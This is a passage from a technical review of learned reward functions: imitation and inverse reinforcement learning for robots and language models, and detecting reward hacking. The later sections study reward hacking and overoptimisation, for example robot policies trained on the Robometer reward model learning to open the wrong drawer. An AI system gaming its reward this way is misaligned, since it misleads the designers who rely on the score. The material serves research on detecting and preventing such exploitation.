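This bias can make a poor method look good. In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) trained a Hopper agent with an untrained discriminator that always output 0.5, so the agent was rewarded only for staying upright. It reached about a third of the expert's score without any demonstrations and outperformed behavioural cloning. The same type of reward failed completely on a simulated arm that had to reach a block quickly, even after the discriminator had trained on 600 human demonstrations.

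Kostrikov and colleagues solve this by learning a reward for the time after the run ends. They add an artificial final state where the agent stays forever, and the discriminator scores it like any other state. If the agent also earns 0.69 per step there, docking is worth 1.3 + 0.81 × 6.9 = 6.9, the same as never docking, so the bias disappears.

One artificial state is not enough when a run can end in several ways. Jena and colleagues tested five grid tasks. In two of them, the run ended early only if the agent reached the goal. In the other three, it could also end in failure, for example when the agent opened the wrong door or stepped in lava. These are the success rates of policies trained alongside the reward:

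| Reward | Empty room | Locked door | Choose a door | Two doors in order | Avoid lava |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always positive, $-\log(1-D)$ | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Always negative, $\log D$ | 100% | 100% | 93% | 83% | 85% |
| Constant, $\log 0.5$ | 100% | 25% | 38% | 0% | 65% |
| Kostrikov and colleagues' method | 100% | 83% | 26% | 70% | 76% |
| Either sign, $\log D-\log(1-D)$ | 100% | 100% | 97% | 91% | 97% |

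Kostrikov and colleagues' method opened the correct door out of four about as often as chance, because it assigns the same final state to every ending. The reward that can be positive or negative did best, because it penalizes each wrong step in a loop. That reward is AIRL's training signal, so it works only while training continues.

Freezing AIRL's function $f$ instead keeps the information but brings back the bias. At the optimum, $f$ is the logarithm of the expert's action probability, which is never positive when the agent picks from a finite list of actions. If the expert chooses between two actions 80% and 20% of the time, $f$ averages −0.50 per step. A new policy that also receives a bonus for randomness at temperature 1 gets 0.50 back per step by copying the expert, so it gains nothing by ending the run early. Without the bonus, copying the expert averages −0.50 per step, and the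 policy can gain by ending the run early.

AIRL's state-only reward has a related weakness, because it equals the true reward only up to an added constant. Adding 0.69 per step to the corridor's true reward raises the value of docking from 0.9 to 2.2 but makes never docking worth 6.9.

### Starting the reward from a cloned policy

The same logarithm can give alternating training a better starting point. Researchers have often tried to save time by cloning the expert first and then improving the cloned policy with adversarial imitation, but the policy usually gets worse as soon as adversarial training begins. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, attribute this to the reward, which still starts from random weights and so misdirects the policy's training.

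Their method, CoPT-AIL, initialises both from one round of behavioural cloning. The policy starts as the clone $\pi_{\mathrm{BC}}$, and the reward starts as

$$r_1(s,a)=\log\pi_{\mathrm{BC}}(a|s)$$

This approximates the function $f$ that AIRL reaches only at the end of a successful run. Ordinary training then alternates between updating the policy and updating the reward.

Xu and colleagues' theorem bounds the imitation gap, which is the expert's true return minus the learner's. Part of this gap comes from the starting reward:

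$$\frac{1}{K}\Big[\big(V^{\pi_E}_{r}-V^{\pi_1}_{r}\big)-\big(V^{\pi_E}_{r_1}-V^{\pi_1}_{r_1}\big)\Big]$$

Here $K$ is the number of training rounds, $r$ is the true reward, $\pi_E$ is the expert's policy and $\pi_1$ is the starting policy. The expression measures how far the starting reward misjudges the expert's lead over the clone. If the true lead is 10 and a random reward shows no lead at all, the contribution is 0.1 after 100 rounds. With CoPT-AIL, Xu and colleagues prove that it is at most of the order of

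$$\frac{C\,|S|\,|A|\,H^2}{KN}$$

apart from logarithmic factors, where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, $H$ is the length of an episode and $N$ is the number of demonstrations. The factor $C$ is the largest ratio between the clone's and the expert's rates of visiting any state. If the clone strays into a state that the expert never visits, $C$ is infinite and the bound says nothing.

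The guarantee applies to finite tables of states and actions, episodes of fixed length and an expert who follows the maximum entropy model. It covers a policy drawn at random from all the rounds of training, during which the reward keeps changing. It therefore doesn't cover a new policy trained on a frozen reward, whether the starting reward or the final one. The clone's probabilities are accurate near the expert's states because there are data there, but a new policy begins away from those states. Like AIRL's $f$, the probabilities also depend on the old dynamics.

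The method learned to imitate the expert at least as fast as the best earlier methods on all eight simulated control tasks, and on four of them it needed far fewer interactions to approach the expert's performance. Cloning only the policy gave little improvement over starting from scratch.

*Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (2026) trains each component only once instead of alternating between the reward and the policy. The training signal for the reward comes from a diffusion policy, which generates actions by removing noise. Because no learner trains alongside the reward, it can't overfit the latest learner, but it also isn't corrected using a learner's mistakes. Its usefulness for training a new policy therefore depends on how well it generalises beyond the demonstrations.

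## Rewards learned from expert text for language models

An expert's written answer is also a demonstration. A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and *rePIRL* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes this as an MDP. The state is the prompt and everything written so far, the action is the next token, and the dynamics append that token to the text.

One problem in GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths questions, asks how much Janet earns a day from her ducks' eggs. The ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. If a model has written "3 + 4 =", the action "7" always adds a "7" to the end of that text.

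### Transfer when the dynamics never change

Appending a token works the same way for every model and every prompt, so nothing corresponds to a reversed motor or two swapped buttons. A reward that contains potential shaping from training still favours the right policies later, as long as the discount factor stays the same. (The dynamics become uncertain again if the model can search the web or run code, because it then receives text it didn't write.)

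The limited coverage of demonstrations remains a problem for learned rewards. Llama 3 picks each token from a vocabulary of 128,000, according to *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, a tutorial by Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026). Any text therefore has about 16 billion possible two-token continuations, and demonstrations contain very few of them. A new policy trained with the reward may face new prompts, start from a different base model, or produce answers unlike any in the reward's training data.

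The bias towards long or short episodes also remains, because a language model determines when its answer ends. If every token gets a positive reward, a longer answer has a higher total reward regardless of its content. Wu and colleagues' method, rePIRL, therefore trains its reward network on the average reward per token instead of the total.

### What fine-tuning already learns

The standard way to use expert answers is supervised fine-tuning, which is behavioural cloning for text. It raises the probability of each token in the expert's answer, given the prompt and the expert's earlier tokens. Zeng and colleagues also describe the inverse problem of finding the reward under which the expert's answers are most probable. In one version, the expert seeks reward but stays close to a default policy $\pi_0$:

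$$\pi^*(y|x)=\frac{\pi_0(y|x)\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}{Z(x)}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the answer, $\beta$ sets the cost of departing from the default, and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_0(y|x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

Suppose $\beta$ is 1, and the expert gives an answer 40% of the time while the default policy gives it 10%. The answer's reward is then $\ln 4$, or about 1.39, plus a constant that is the same for every answer to that prompt.

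With unlimited demonstrations and no restriction on the reward, IRL and fine-tuning therefore both recover the expert's policy. A learned reward can do better than fine-tuning only when data are limited. One possible advantage is that the policy trains on its own text, including its mistakes, whereas fine-tuning uses only the expert's text. Another is that the policy can learn to reason even if the demonstrations contain only answers.

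### A critic that scores every token

*Learning a Dense Reasoning Reward Model from Expert Demonstration* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) applies adversarial IRL to written solutions. The critic is a small language model whose body encodes the prompt and the text so far as a vector. A linear layer decodes this vector into $D$, the probability that the latest token came from an expert's solution rather than the policy's. The token's reward is $\log D-\log(1-D)$, which is 1.39 for $D=0.8$, 0 for $D=0.5$ and −1.39 for $D=0.2$.

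For each problem, the policy generates 16 solutions, and the method rescales their rewards relative to one another before updating the policy. The same update also includes the expert's solution, and Fanconi and colleagues call this a weak form of fine-tuning.

Unlike AIRL's discriminator, this critic doesn't contain the policy's probabilities, so its reward would become the same for all solutions if the policy matched the expert. To give the critic a difference to learn even then, the researchers corrupt solutions by flipping the sign of an operation, changing a number or swapping the final answer with an earlier result, and label them as non-expert. For the eggs problem, a corrupted solution might end in 7 instead of 18. Adding such examples raised the accuracy of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters from 31% to 49%.

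The first version of the method, from October 2025, used GSM8K. The table compares it with fine-tuning on the same solutions and with reinforcement learning that rewards only a correct final answer:

| Policy | Fine-tuning | Learned reward | Answer check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 54% | 51% | 80% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 55% | 32% | 57% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 67% | 71% | 88% |
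| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 55% | 49% | 73% |

The learned reward beat fine-tuning for only one of the four models. One reason may be that the critic partly rewarded format. For the larger Llama model, the discounted reward correlated at 0.30 with correctness and 0.21 with whether the answer was a whole number. For the smaller Llama model, which fell furthest behind fine-tuning, these correlations were 0.38 and 0.39.

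Later versions, under the name R-AIRL, add medical questions from MedReason and exam questions from MMLU-Pro. They also compare sparse rewards, which give the whole solution one score, with dense rewards, which score every token, and interval rewards, which fall in between. R-AIRL beat fine-tuning in seven of nine combinations of model and dataset.

The improved critic also uses information about whether the policy's final answer matches the expert's. Removing this information lowered accuracy from 56% to 31% in one test. Much of R-AIRL's success may therefore come from the expert's final answer, which an ordinary answer check would also use.

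### Learning to reason from answers alone

Many demonstrations contain an answer but no reasoning. To fit a policy that reasons first, fine-tuning would have to add up the answer's probability over every possible chain of reasoning, which is infeasible. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) introduces Relativistic Adversarial Reasoning Optimization (RARO), which lets the policy reason freely and rewards only its answer.

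RARO's critic also reasons in words. It reads a question with one expert answer and one policy answer, then either picks the one it thinks is the expert's or declares a tie. In the maths experiments, the critic receives a reward of 1 for picking the expert's answer and 0.55 for a tie, so it should pick an answer if it is 70% sure and declare a tie if it would be guessing. The policy receives 1 if the critic picks its answer and 0.6 for a tie. Once the two answers are equally good, the policy can receive a steady 0.6 instead of a random 0 or 1.

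A single language model serves as both policy and critic. Half of the critic's comparisons come from a buffer of earlier policy answers, which serves the same purpose as EvIL's buffer. On DeepMath, a set of about 103,000 maths problems, removing the buffer lowered the smallest model's accuracy from 41.3% to 35.4%. Removing the critic's reasoning instead lowered it to 35.9%, because the critic then rated every comparison a tie.

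Cai and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. In Countdown, the model must combine four numbers to make 24. GPT-5 supplied the demonstrations for this task. In the poetry task, GPT-5 wrote prompts for about 40,000 published poems and judged whether the model's poem was better than the published one.

| Task and model size | Base model | Fine-tuning | RARO | Answer check |
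|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 1.5 billion | 2.0% | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| DeepMath, 1.5 billion | 29.6% | 35.7% | 41.3% | 50.9% |
| DeepMath, 7 billion | 44.2% | 42.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Poetry wins, 7 billion | 1.2% | 5.9% | 25.0% | Not possible |

RARO also beat a method that rewards reasoning for making the expert's answer more probable. With the largest model, that method scored 49.3% on DeepMath and won 3.9% of the poetry comparisons.

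The fine-tuned models learned to answer immediately, while RARO's could first write up to 2,048 tokens of reasoning. With 256 tokens on Countdown, RARO scored 33.1%, below fine-tuning. It matched fine-tuning at 512 tokens and reached 61.3% at 4,096. DeepMath comes with example reasoning, but Cai and colleagues discarded it for every method. They also fine-tuned models on reasoning that the base model had generated to justify the expert's answers, and the largest scored 48.6%. The experiments show that RARO can teach reasoning when demonstrations lack it, but they don't show that it would beat fine-tuning on good written reasoning.

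### Adding a learned reward to an answer check

rePIRL also learns a reward for each token, but it adapts guided cost learning, which corrects for the policy being out of date. Correct solutions by the policy count as expert demonstrations, and only failed ones count against the policy, so the reward network also benefits from an answer check. Without the added correct solutions, the average maths score of the smaller model below fell from 33.5% to 31.7%.

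The demonstrations were four solutions by Claude 3.7 Sonnet to each of 7,000 maths and 7,000 coding problems. In the main experiments, the policy's reward was the answer check plus the learned reward with a weight of 0.05 or 0.1. These are average scores on five maths and two coding benchmarks:

| Training | Qwen2.5-3B, maths | Qwen2.5-3B, coding | Qwen3-4B, maths | Qwen3-4B, coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
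| None (base model) | 28.4 | 22.5 | 30.5 | 34.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 20.6 | 21.4 | 25.7 | 31.5 |
| Fine-tuning, then answer check | 25.7 | 21.6 | 34.7 | 35.3 |
| Answer check alone | 31.7 | 24.1 | 38.4 | 35.5 |
| PRIME | 29.9 | 25.2 | 39.3 | 31.1 |
| rePIRL | 33.5 | 27.7 | 41.6 | 39.8 |

PRIME, an earlier method, derives token rewards from answer checks without demonstrations. Fine-tuning on Claude's solutions made both models worse, so outperforming it is only weak evidence for rePIRL. Training with an answer check alone is a stronger baseline, and rePIRL beat it by 1.8 to 4.3 points.

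The lead in maths is less secure than the lead in coding. One of the five maths benchmarks, AIME 2024, has only 30 problems. With the smaller model, rePIRL solved three of them and the answer-check policy solved one. Those two extra problems account for 1.3 points of rePIRL's 1.8-point lead. When Wu and colleagues averaged over 16 randomly sampled answers per problem, rePIRL's lead in maths was 0.7 points for the smaller model and 1.2 for the larger.

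### Choosing among finished answers

A trained critic can also pick the best of several answers that a policy has already written, which is easier than training a policy. Fanconi and colleagues compared R-AIRL's critics with a majority vote, which picks the most common final answer and needs no critic. The table shows accuracy with 16 answers per question:

| Model and dataset | Random answer | Majority vote | Highest sparse reward | Highest dense reward | Vote weighted by sparse reward |
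|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | 70.1% | 85.7% | 81.4% | 81.2% | 86.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU-Pro | 48.1% | 55.6% | 55.1% | 48.6% | 56.7% |
| Llama 3.1-8B, GSM8K | 66.6% | 71.2% | 70.3% | 73.1% | 71.8% |
| Llama 3.1-8B, MMLU-Pro | 47.2% | 54.8% | 47.0% | 50.4% | 55.5% |

With 16 answers, the critic alone usually did worse than a majority vote, and using it to weight the votes added about one point. The critic helped more with only two answers, where a vote can't break a tie. In that setting, the dense reward raised the Qwen model's accuracy on GSM8K from 70.1% to 76.5%, while voting reached 70.4%.

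A reward can help locate a mistake only if it varies within a solution. In Fanconi and colleagues' examples, the dense reward drops sharply at the first wrong step, and on GSM8K the rewards of correct and incorrect solutions diverge. But dense rewards can be worse for judging whole answers. On MMLU-Pro, the Qwen model's dense critic ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one 60% of the time, compared with 71% for its sparse critic.

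RARO's critic picks answers in a knockout tournament. With 16 candidates, this raised the largest model's accuracy on DeepMath from 57.8% to 68.4%. On poetry, the tournament left the largest model's win rate at 25.0%, even though a critic should be especially valuable there because poems can't be put to a majority vote. Choosing answers by rePIRL's reward worked better than a majority vote on AIME 2024, and accuracy kept improving with more candidates.

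### When the extra cost paid off

Cai and colleagues used 8 GPUs to fine-tune their largest model and 32 for RARO. Each RARO training step took 15% to 32% longer than a step with an answer check, and RARO needed more steps on Countdown. Training the smaller model on maths took 13.3 hours with rePIRL and 9 hours with an answer check alone. A smaller reward network would need less compute, but when rePIRL's was replaced with one about half the size, its lead over the answer check in maths fell to 0.1 points for the smaller model and 0.3 for the larger.

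Learning a reward was easiest to justify in poetry, where no program can check the answer and fine-tuning won few comparisons. Where a program could check answers, training on the check alone produced better policies than RARO or the first version of R-AIRL. Adding rePIRL's learned reward to the check, even with a small weight, gave better average scores than the check alone. Fine-tuning also compares better with learned rewards when full written solutions are available, as in the first R-AIRL results on GSM8K.

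### Training a new policy on the frozen reward

A reward that can train later policies would only have to be learned once. Neither R-AIRL nor RARO has been tested this way, because in both cases the researchers always trained the critic and the policy together and reused the finished critic only on existing answers. RARO's critic would be hard to reuse for training because it needs an expert answer to compare with each policy answer. Cai and colleagues also report that it may rate very different answers as better at different stages of training.

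Wu and colleagues tested retraining by freezing the reward network they had trained from Qwen3-4B-Base and using it to train a new copy of the same model on MATH, a set of competition problems, without an answer check. The new policy improved substantially and did about as well as one trained with an answer check. On problems that the base model couldn't solve, it improved earlier and reached higher final accuracy than the policy trained with an answer check.

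This is a better result than the retraining failures in robot control would suggest, but the test was also easier. A new robot policy starts with almost random movements, whereas this one started as a competent language model. Its first answers probably resembled those of the original policy, which had started from the same model and supplied the reward network's training data. A different base model might write solutions unlike any in that data.

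When training the new policy, Wu and colleagues also subtracted 1 from the learned reward whenever an answer had the wrong format, to make it harder for the policy to score well without solving the problem.

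## How policies exploit learned rewards

Wu and colleagues' format penalty prevents one way of earning a high learned reward without solving the problem. A policy can still learn others, because training reinforces any behaviour that the learned reward scores too highly. Researchers call this reward hacking, and they call it overoptimisation when true performance rises at first and then falls while the learned reward keeps rising. *RubricArmor* (2026) cites the best-known evidence, a 2023 study of language models by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton. In that study, training on a learned reward beyond a certain point lowered the score from a separate "gold" reward model.

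### What optimisation does to each outcome

Designers often start from a policy that already works fairly well and penalise it for moving away from its initial behaviour $\pi_0$. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, give the usual objective for language models:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

The best policy has the same form as the policy of the expert who stays close to a default policy. Optimisation multiplies the default policy's probability of each outcome by $\exp(r/\beta)$, where $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ is the temperature, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

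Suppose a robot opens the correct drawer in 20% of its runs, opens the wrong one in 15% and achieves nothing in the remaining 65%. A learned reward scores these outcomes 0.8, 0.75 and 0.2, respectively. The true reward is 1 for success and 0 otherwise. The temperature is 0.5.

| Outcome | Before training | Multiplier | After training on the learned reward | After training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
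| Success | 20% | 4.95 | 38% | 65% |
| Wrong drawer | 15% | 4.48 | 26% | 7% |
| Other failure | 65% | 1.49 | 37% | 29% |

The learned reward scores success higher than the wrong drawer, yet both become more frequent. When the penalty is strong, an outcome becomes more likely if its average score is above the average over all runs, which is 0.40 here. Both outcomes score far above that, so they replace some of the runs that achieve nothing.

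Now suppose the wrong drawer scores 0.85 instead of 0.75. At a temperature of 0.5, success still rises to 36%, and at 0.2 it reaches 47%. It then falls to 33% at 0.05 and 1% at 0.01, where the policy chooses the wrong drawer 99% of the time. This decline is called overoptimisation. Weak optimisation makes any outcome with an above-average score more likely, but as the temperature falls and optimisation strengthens, nearly all the probability moves to the highest-scoring outcome.

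### Two reward models for robot videos

A general reward model scores videos of many robot tasks from a written instruction, so a designer doesn't need new demonstrations for each task. *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) builds one from a 4-billion-parameter vision-language model, which serves as the encoder. It inserts extra tokens among the video frames, and small decoders turn the model's internal vectors at these tokens into three outputs: the progress so far, the probability that the task is complete, and which of two videos shows the better attempt.

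The training data contain more than a million recordings from 21 types of robot, including many failures. In a successful demonstration, the progress label rises evenly with time, so the fourth of eight frames gets 0.5. Most failures have no such labels, so the model learns from them only by comparing them with better attempts. It also trains on demonstrations played partly backwards, and on recordings paired with an instruction for a different task, which are given a progress label of 0. Liang and colleagues report that robots trained with Robometer succeeded 2.4 to 4.5 times as often as those trained with the best alternative.

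RoboReward-8B, a 2026 model by Tony Lee and colleagues, rates a video from 1 to 5. Liang and colleagues found that it gives high ratings to robots that handle the wrong object, and that these ratings reinforce the mistake during training.

### Opening the wrong drawer

In *CRITICHACK*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) froze both models and used their scores to train simulated robot arms. The instruction was to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. An attempt succeeded if the arm opened the middle drawer by at least 54 mm. It counted as a wrong-object failure if the arm missed that target and pulled the upper drawer more than 20 mm further out.

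The initial policy had learned from demonstrations. It succeeded in 17.2% of runs and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. Each training run then lasted 5,040 episodes. As a control, the researchers trained the same policy on how far the middle drawer had really opened. The table shows the changes in percentage points over 512 test runs per policy:

| Reward | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
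| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer with its authors' training recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| True completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Over eight runs with each reward, training with Robometer produced 8.3 percentage points more wrong-object failures than training with true completion. This control shows that the task and the training algorithm did not cause the extra failures. A designer who tracked only the success rate would have missed them and concluded that Robometer was working.

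The recipe in the third row ends an episode as soon as Robometer's success probability exceeds 0.6. In a related set of runs, 89% of wrong-object failures passed this test, but only 73% of successes did.

The effect also appeared when the policies were tested on a physical arm without further training, in 120 trials for each kind of policy. Wrong-object failures rose from 8.3% with the initial policy to 24.2% after training on Robometer, compared with 10.0% after training on true completion. Success rose from 10.8% to 17.5% with Robometer and to 20.0% with true completion. The 14-point gap in wrong-object failures has a margin of error of about 10 points either way, so it is more certain that the gap exists than how large it is.

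Stronger optimisation produced the collapse the formula predicts. In a restricted setup, the policy stayed fixed and training could only choose among 24 fixed noise sequences. In one run, Robometer's average score rose from 0.30 to 0.79, while successes fell from 12 to 4 out of 64 and wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54.

### Why the reward looked accurate

In a ranking test on the initial policy's runs, Robometer scored successes above failures 85% of the time. But when the failures involved the wrong object, it scored successes higher only 54% of the time, barely better than chance.

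The overall figure is a weighted average. Of the 424 failures, 72 involved the wrong drawer and 352 were other failures, against which successes won 91.4% of the time:

$$0.17\times 0.539 + 0.83\times 0.914 = 0.85$$

Even if every wrong-object failure had outscored every success, the total would still have been 0.76, because most of the test consists of easy comparisons between successes and runs in which the arm barely moved a drawer. A policy produces fewer of those easy runs as it trains.

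To find the cause, Luo and colleagues rescored the same videos with other instructions. With "pick up the cup", all scores fell to almost zero. With "open the top drawer", videos of the middle drawer opening still scored higher than videos of the top drawer opening (0.75 versus 0.60). Robometer's score therefore depends on the kind of task but hardly on which drawer the instruction names. RoboReward had the same problem. Robometer's mismatched training videos come from different tasks, which may explain why it barely distinguishes between the drawers. Luo and colleagues recommend adding training examples of the same action on another object in the scene.

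### A check before training

The reweighting formula needs only the initial policy's runs, so Luo and colleagues turned it into a test that a designer can carry out in advance:

1. Run the initial policy a few hundred times.
2. Label each run as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every run with the learned reward.
4. Reject the reward if wrong-object failures score higher on average than the runs they compete with.

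In the drawer task, a wrong-object failure can replace any other run, so the check compares the average score for wrong-object failures with the average for all runs. Robometer failed the check because it gave wrong-object failures an average score of 0.61, compared with 0.32 for all runs.

In the stacking task, a simulated arm had to put a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube nearby. The initial policy mostly chose a cube by its position, so when it stacked the decoy, it did so instead of stacking the target. Robometer gave higher scores to cubes stacked from the second position, and when the decoy was near-red, position affected the score more than which cube was stacked. Luo and colleagues therefore predicted trouble only if the near-red decoy was always in the second position.

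Training confirmed the prediction. With the decoy in the second position, training on Robometer's reward raised wrong stacks from 20% to 69%, while training on the true reward eliminated them. When the two cubes swapped places, training on Robometer's reward cut wrong stacks from 18% to zero, and success reached 88%. A designer who tested only this arrangement would have approved a reward that mostly responded to position. Wrong stacks also disappeared in a third arrangement, which mixed near-red and blue decoys in training.

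The check's prediction was correct in all nine studies, and in seven of them the researchers made it before training. The check takes at most 512 runs, while training once takes 5,040. On a physical robot, a person can label the videos by hand.

But the designer has to know which runs to compare the failures with. In the harmless stacking arrangement, wrong stacks averaged 0.52 and all runs averaged 0.34, so a comparison with all runs would have raised a false alarm. The right comparison was with successful stacks, which averaged 0.73. The designer also has to think of a failure before labeling it.

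More basically, reweighting covers only behaviour the initial policy already shows. Fine-tuning can create new behaviour, and a freshly initialised policy may never open any drawer, so its runs would give no information about opening the wrong one. The formula also predicts the direction of a change more reliably than its size. For one control reward, it predicted a 33-point gain in success, but the actual gain was 16 points.

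### Removing credit for the wrong object

Luo and colleagues fixed the reward without retraining Robometer. After each simulated run, they restored the scene at each of the eight scored frames, moved every object that the instruction didn't name back to its original place, and rendered the images again. Robometer then scored the new images. If the arm had opened the upper drawer instead of the middle one, the new images showed both drawers closed.

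This lowered the average score of wrong-object failures in the drawer task from 0.61 to 0.19, while successes kept most of their score. After training, success was 14.1 points higher and wrong-object failures only 1.9 points higher, about the same as with true completion. In the bad stacking arrangement, wrong stacks disappeared and success rose from 19% to 82%. Policies trained this way in simulation made fewer wrong-object failures on the physical arm, 10.8% compared with 24.2%.

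Rendering the images again without moving anything back did not help. A simpler rule, which gave no reward if any unnamed object had moved more than a millimetre, reduced successes from 88 to 25 out of 512. Successful runs almost always nudged another drawer, so the rule withheld their reward too.

The repair needs a simulator that can reset individual objects during training. It also assumes that unnamed objects should stay where they are. If a robot has to move a box to fetch a cup, the altered images would show the box back in the way. The repair also doesn't correct errors involving the right object, such as a reward for a drawer that is only half open.

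### A reward that rises while the task is never solved

In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to fit a nut onto a peg with a simulated arm. For the reward, they asked an off-the-shelf vision-language model whether the arm had succeeded. The predicted reward rose throughout training, but the arm never completed the task. The model often output "yes" as soon as the arm picked up the nut.

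Their method, Demo2Reward, uses demonstrations to correct the question instead of the model. It cuts each demonstration into clips that all begin at the start and end at successive frames. A person labels whether the task is complete at the end of each clip, so even a successful demonstration supplies many examples of "not yet". The correction then repeats three steps up to 100 times:

1. Show a second vision-language model the current instruction and some of the clips it gets wrong.
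2. Ask for a better instruction.
3. Keep the new instruction if it scores higher on all the clips.

The score is the share of unfinished clips that the reward model rejects, plus 0.01 times the share of finished clips that it accepts. On a can-moving task, the reward model with the original instruction accepted every finished clip but also 26.1% of the unfinished ones, for a score of 0.749. With the best new instruction, it accepted no unfinished clips and 68.8% of the finished ones, for a score of 1.007.

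This is a reasonable trade-off for a training reward, because missed successes slow learning, while false ones can teach the policy the wrong behavior. But an instruction that made the model reject everything would score almost as high, at 1.000. Gumbsch and colleagues found that the search rarely recovers once it reaches such an instruction, so they ran it ten times and kept the best result.

In simulation, with three demonstrations per task, the corrected rewards trained better policies than the original instruction did, raising success rates by up to 40%. They also beat RoboReward and other reward models on four simulated tasks. On a physical arm that had to put a lid on a pot, the corrected reward matched a hand-written success test after ten demonstrations.

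The perfect rejection rate comes from the same clips that guided the search, so it may not hold under different lighting or from another camera angle. The clips also show only the right task before it is finished, never the wrong task completed, so they might not expose a reward that accepts the wrong drawer.

### Distances between rewards

In a simulator, the designer often has the true reward and can compare it with the learned one directly. The comparison should ignore scale and potential shaping, which don't change the best policy. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced the EPIC distance for this purpose. It first transforms each reward $R$ into

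$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

where $S$, $A$ and $S'$ are independent random draws of a state, an action and another state. If a shaping term is added to $R$, its contributions to the four parts cancel. EPIC then takes the correlation $\rho$ between the two transformed rewards and returns $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$, which is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for exact opposites.

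Gleave and colleagues prove that the distance limits how much return the optimal policy for one reward can lose when measured by the other, even under changed dynamics. But the independent draws include jumps between states that no robot could make. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that the learned reward may be inaccurate on these jumps because it was never trained on them.

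In *STARC*, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) take the environment's dynamics into account when comparing two rewards. One version of their method replaces each reward with a list of every action's advantage under a fixed reference policy, scales both lists to length 1 and takes half the distance between them. This distance ignores shaping, scale and any movement of reward between an action's possible outcomes. They prove that it gives both an upper and a lower bound on the worst loss from optimising the wrong reward, and that EPIC gives neither under their definition of that loss.

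A STARC distance computed with the training environment's dynamics doesn't detect the failure of transfer in the earlier two-button example. The true reward was 1 for reaching C, and the learned reward was −1 for pressing left. If the reference policy presses each button half the time, both rewards give advantages of −0.5 for left and 0.5 for right, so the STARC distance is 0. After the buttons swap destinations, the true advantages change sign while the learned ones stay the same, and the distance is 1. EPIC, which doesn't use the dynamics, gives a distance above 0 even before the swap.

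Either distance can also be small despite a rare error, just as a correlation can be high despite one. The earlier decoder, which overrates one worthless state in a thousand by 3, has an EPIC distance of only about 0.09 from the true reward if every state is equally likely to be drawn. Neither distance can be computed when the true reward exists only as a person's preferences.

### Ensembles and penalties

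Averaging several reward models, as EvIL does with its discriminators, removes false peaks that only one of them has, but it doesn't help if they all make the same mistake. RoboReward gave wrong-object failures an average score of 0.95 and all runs 0.79. Averaging its scores with Robometer's gives 0.78 for wrong-object failures and 0.56 for all runs, so the combined reward would also fail Luo and colleagues' check. Both models start from versions of Qwen3-VL, which may be one reason they share this fault.

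Other methods penalise a policy for going where there is little data. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 150 ways of scoring robot behaviour, describes two such methods that train on fixed recordings. MOPO lowers the reward where an ensemble of models makes uncertain predictions about what happens next, and MOReL treats state-action pairs as unknown when its models disagree. These penalties can keep a policy away from unfamiliar states with false rewards. But the wrong drawer isn't unfamiliar, since the initial policy already opened it in 14% of runs.

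A penalty for moving away from the initial policy has the same gap, and the reweighting formula already includes such a penalty. In a second drawer study, Luo and colleagues measured the policy at four points during training. Wrong-object failures had risen by 0.7, 2.0, 2.7 and 3.8 points, and successes by 1.1, 3.1, 6.2 and 8.4. Stopping training earlier would have meant fewer of these failures but also fewer successes. Policies trained on better rewards moved about as far from the same starting point without the rise in wrong-object failures.

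### Updating the reward during training

If a designer labels the policy's runs and retrains the reward on them, the reward can account for mistakes that don't appear in the demonstrations. Luo and colleagues trained a small classifier on 384 labelled runs, some from policies that had exploited learned rewards. In the second drawer study, training a policy with this classifier as its only reward raised success by 15.8 points without increasing wrong-object failures. Multiplying the classifier's output by Robometer's score brought no further gain.

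The correction covers only the mistakes made so far. Wan and colleagues note that each round of training moves the policy towards regions where the current reward is wrong, so an earlier correction can stop working. The labels also have to come from a source that doesn't share the reward's fault. If Robometer labelled the new runs, it would approve most of the wrong drawers again. Wang, Tian and colleagues warn that a policy and its evaluator can develop the same blind spots in this way.

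### Judges the policy never trained on

A designer can also leave the reward unchanged and use other judges to detect exploitation. Wan and colleagues propose scoring the first and last versions of a policy with both the training reward and a panel of judges not used in training, then dividing the panel's gain by the training reward's gain. If the training reward rises from 0.40 to 0.70 and the panel's score from 0.42 to 0.48, the ratio is 0.06 ÷ 0.30 = 0.2, so a fifth of the improvement appears in the panel's score.

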